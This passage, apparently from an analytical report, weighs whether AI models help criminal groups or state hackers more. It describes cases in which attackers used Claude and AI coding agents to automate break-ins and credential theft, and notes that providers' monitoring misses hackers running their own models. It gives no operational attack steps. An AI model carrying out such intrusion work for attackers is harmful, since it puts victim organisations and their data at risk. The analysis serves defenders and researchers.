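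The predicted increase in attacks took longer to appear. The NCSC forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks in the two years to 2025. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced models would probably increase the risk over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). But three months later, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in security updates.

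The NCSC's "marked rise" came two months later. The Five Eyes were therefore right that the risk would rise within months, at least for attacks in general. Whether attacks by states increased is less clear, because the agencies reporting the rise have not said how many of the attackers worked for governments.

### Hultquist's case that criminals gain more

John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, believes AI will on average help smaller criminal groups more than states. He told CyberScoop in February 2026 that spies may not benefit much from speed and scale if these make an operation easier to detect.

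Hultquist's best evidence is a campaign by UNC6780, the criminal group that steals and sells credentials for AI tools. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* reports that the hackers broke into a company's cloud system and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a search for other organisations' credentials. The whole campaign took less than six hours and collected thousands of credentials. The agents fixed problems and kept changing the addresses they attacked from. The NCSC's finding that these frameworks are noisy also supports Hultquist.

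His view implies that criminals will run the largest and fastest automated campaigns, while spies will mostly use AI away from their victims' networks, for example to research targets or write malware. Several cases from 2026 fit this. GTG-20006 rebuilt its malware automatically but had people choose its targets, and exploit_agent, which needed much less supervision, had no known link to a state.

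GTG-1002 is a clear exception, because it used Claude for most stages of its break-ins in 2025, but it may not remain one for long. Otto reports that Google has since seen a China-linked group building an automated attack framework, probably for spying. Google also saw free frameworks used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia, although Otto does not say who was behind this activity.

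Hultquist's argument applies less to states that, as Uren noted, accept a high risk of discovery. North Korean cryptocurrency thieves, for example, often have as much reason to hurry as ordinary criminals do.

A spy who uses AI quietly is also hard to tell apart from one who doesn't use it. Criminals may appear to automate more partly because their attacks are easier to notice. The small number of known automated spying campaigns is therefore only weak evidence for Hultquist's view, even if he is right about the risks of attracting attention.

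### Anthropic's case that the skill gap has closed

Guru and colleagues go further and argue that low-risk and high-risk attackers now differ mainly in how well they organise AI agents to carry out the stages of an attack autonomously, and that technical skill no longer separates the two groups.

Half the accounts in the study used at least 16 of the methods in MITRE's catalogue. Five years ago, according to the study, that range might have suggested a well-funded group. GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score, used 30 methods, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The FBI's November alert gives this finding some support from outside the AI industry. It warns that the free framework lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

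Guru and colleagues also compared users' technical skill with the rest of their risk scores and found a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Skill therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the scores.

This doesn't show that beginners now succeed as often as experts. The score measures how worrying a person's use of Claude is, so two people who ask for help stealing passwords may get similar scores even if only one can use the answer without getting caught. Asking about 16 methods is also easier than carrying them out. The correlation might be stronger if the study included the skilled hackers who avoided detection.

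Organising agents takes skill too, although free frameworks now automate much of the work, and many people use them. Salina Post reported that researchers had found more than 1,600 publicly accessible control panels for one framework by early November. Some probably belonged to people testing their own defences, but an expert spy would be unlikely to leave one exposed.

If Anthropic is right, small groups should be able to run campaigns that once needed a state's resources. This has happened to some extent. The French-speaking activist who used stolen keys broke into at least 14 organisations, and UNC6780 collected credentials on a scale that Google associates with better-funded groups. AI seems to have done more than save these hackers time. The same may be true of GTG-10007, whose two known student members had help from agents that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

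AI has narrowed the gap between amateurs and state hackers in what they can attempt, but there is much less evidence that it has closed the gap in how long they can avoid detection. The China-linked group UNC6508 spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America for several years, according to SecurityWeek. It is harder to find an amateur who has used AI to stay unnoticed in a well-defended network for years. Besides technical skill, spying takes patience and people who can make use of the stolen information.

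The evidence so far best supports the view that AI mainly speeds up the work state hackers already do. Hultquist and Anthropic are both more persuasive about criminals and amateurs than about states, because criminals and amateurs started with fewer people and less skill and so had more to gain.

### What providers' reports leave out

All these arguments rely heavily on AI companies' reports, and each company sees only how its own models are used. When CyberScoop covered Google's findings in February 2026, Google had not seen any state group use Gemini to automate large parts of an attack. Anthropic had caught GTG-1002 doing that with Claude the previous autumn. Someone with only Google's records could reasonably have concluded that states were not yet automating attacks to that extent.

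Hackers who run their own models, as UNC6508 apparently did, leave no record with any provider. Google has an advantage here because it also investigates break-ins for victims, but it can investigate only the break-ins it learns about.

Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they have reason to favor unusual ones, which attract more attention and are more useful to other investigators than another request to translate a phishing email. A reader who sees only those cases will probably overestimate how much a typical state hacker gains from AI. But hackers who escape notice may gain more than those who get caught, in which case the published cases understate how much AI helps the most capable groups. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

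The number of cases can also rise because providers look harder or publish more often. If Anthropic bans twice as many hackers after improving its classifiers, the threat will seem to have grown even if the number of hackers has stayed the same.

Measuring how much AI has helped state hackers requires comparing what they did with it to what they could have done without it. Even perfect records of what they asked AI models would not show what they could have done without it. Anthropic's Jacob Klein had to rely on a hypothetical campaign when he estimated that GTG-1002's work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

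Records from victims can help measure AI's effect, because they show what attackers achieved whichever model they used. The telecoms company Verizon found that 31% of the breaches in its 2026 study began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Mishcon de Reya. AI may have contributed to the rise, but Verizon's figure doesn't separate out the effect of AI or the share of breaches that states carried out.

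A better test would follow the same state groups over several years and compare their hacking before and after they adopted AI, measuring how many organisations they broke into and how long they took to steal anything. Investigators would still have to allow for changes in the groups' staff, budgets and orders. But they could use victims' records, so the test wouldn't depend on the hackers using a model that somebody was monitoring.
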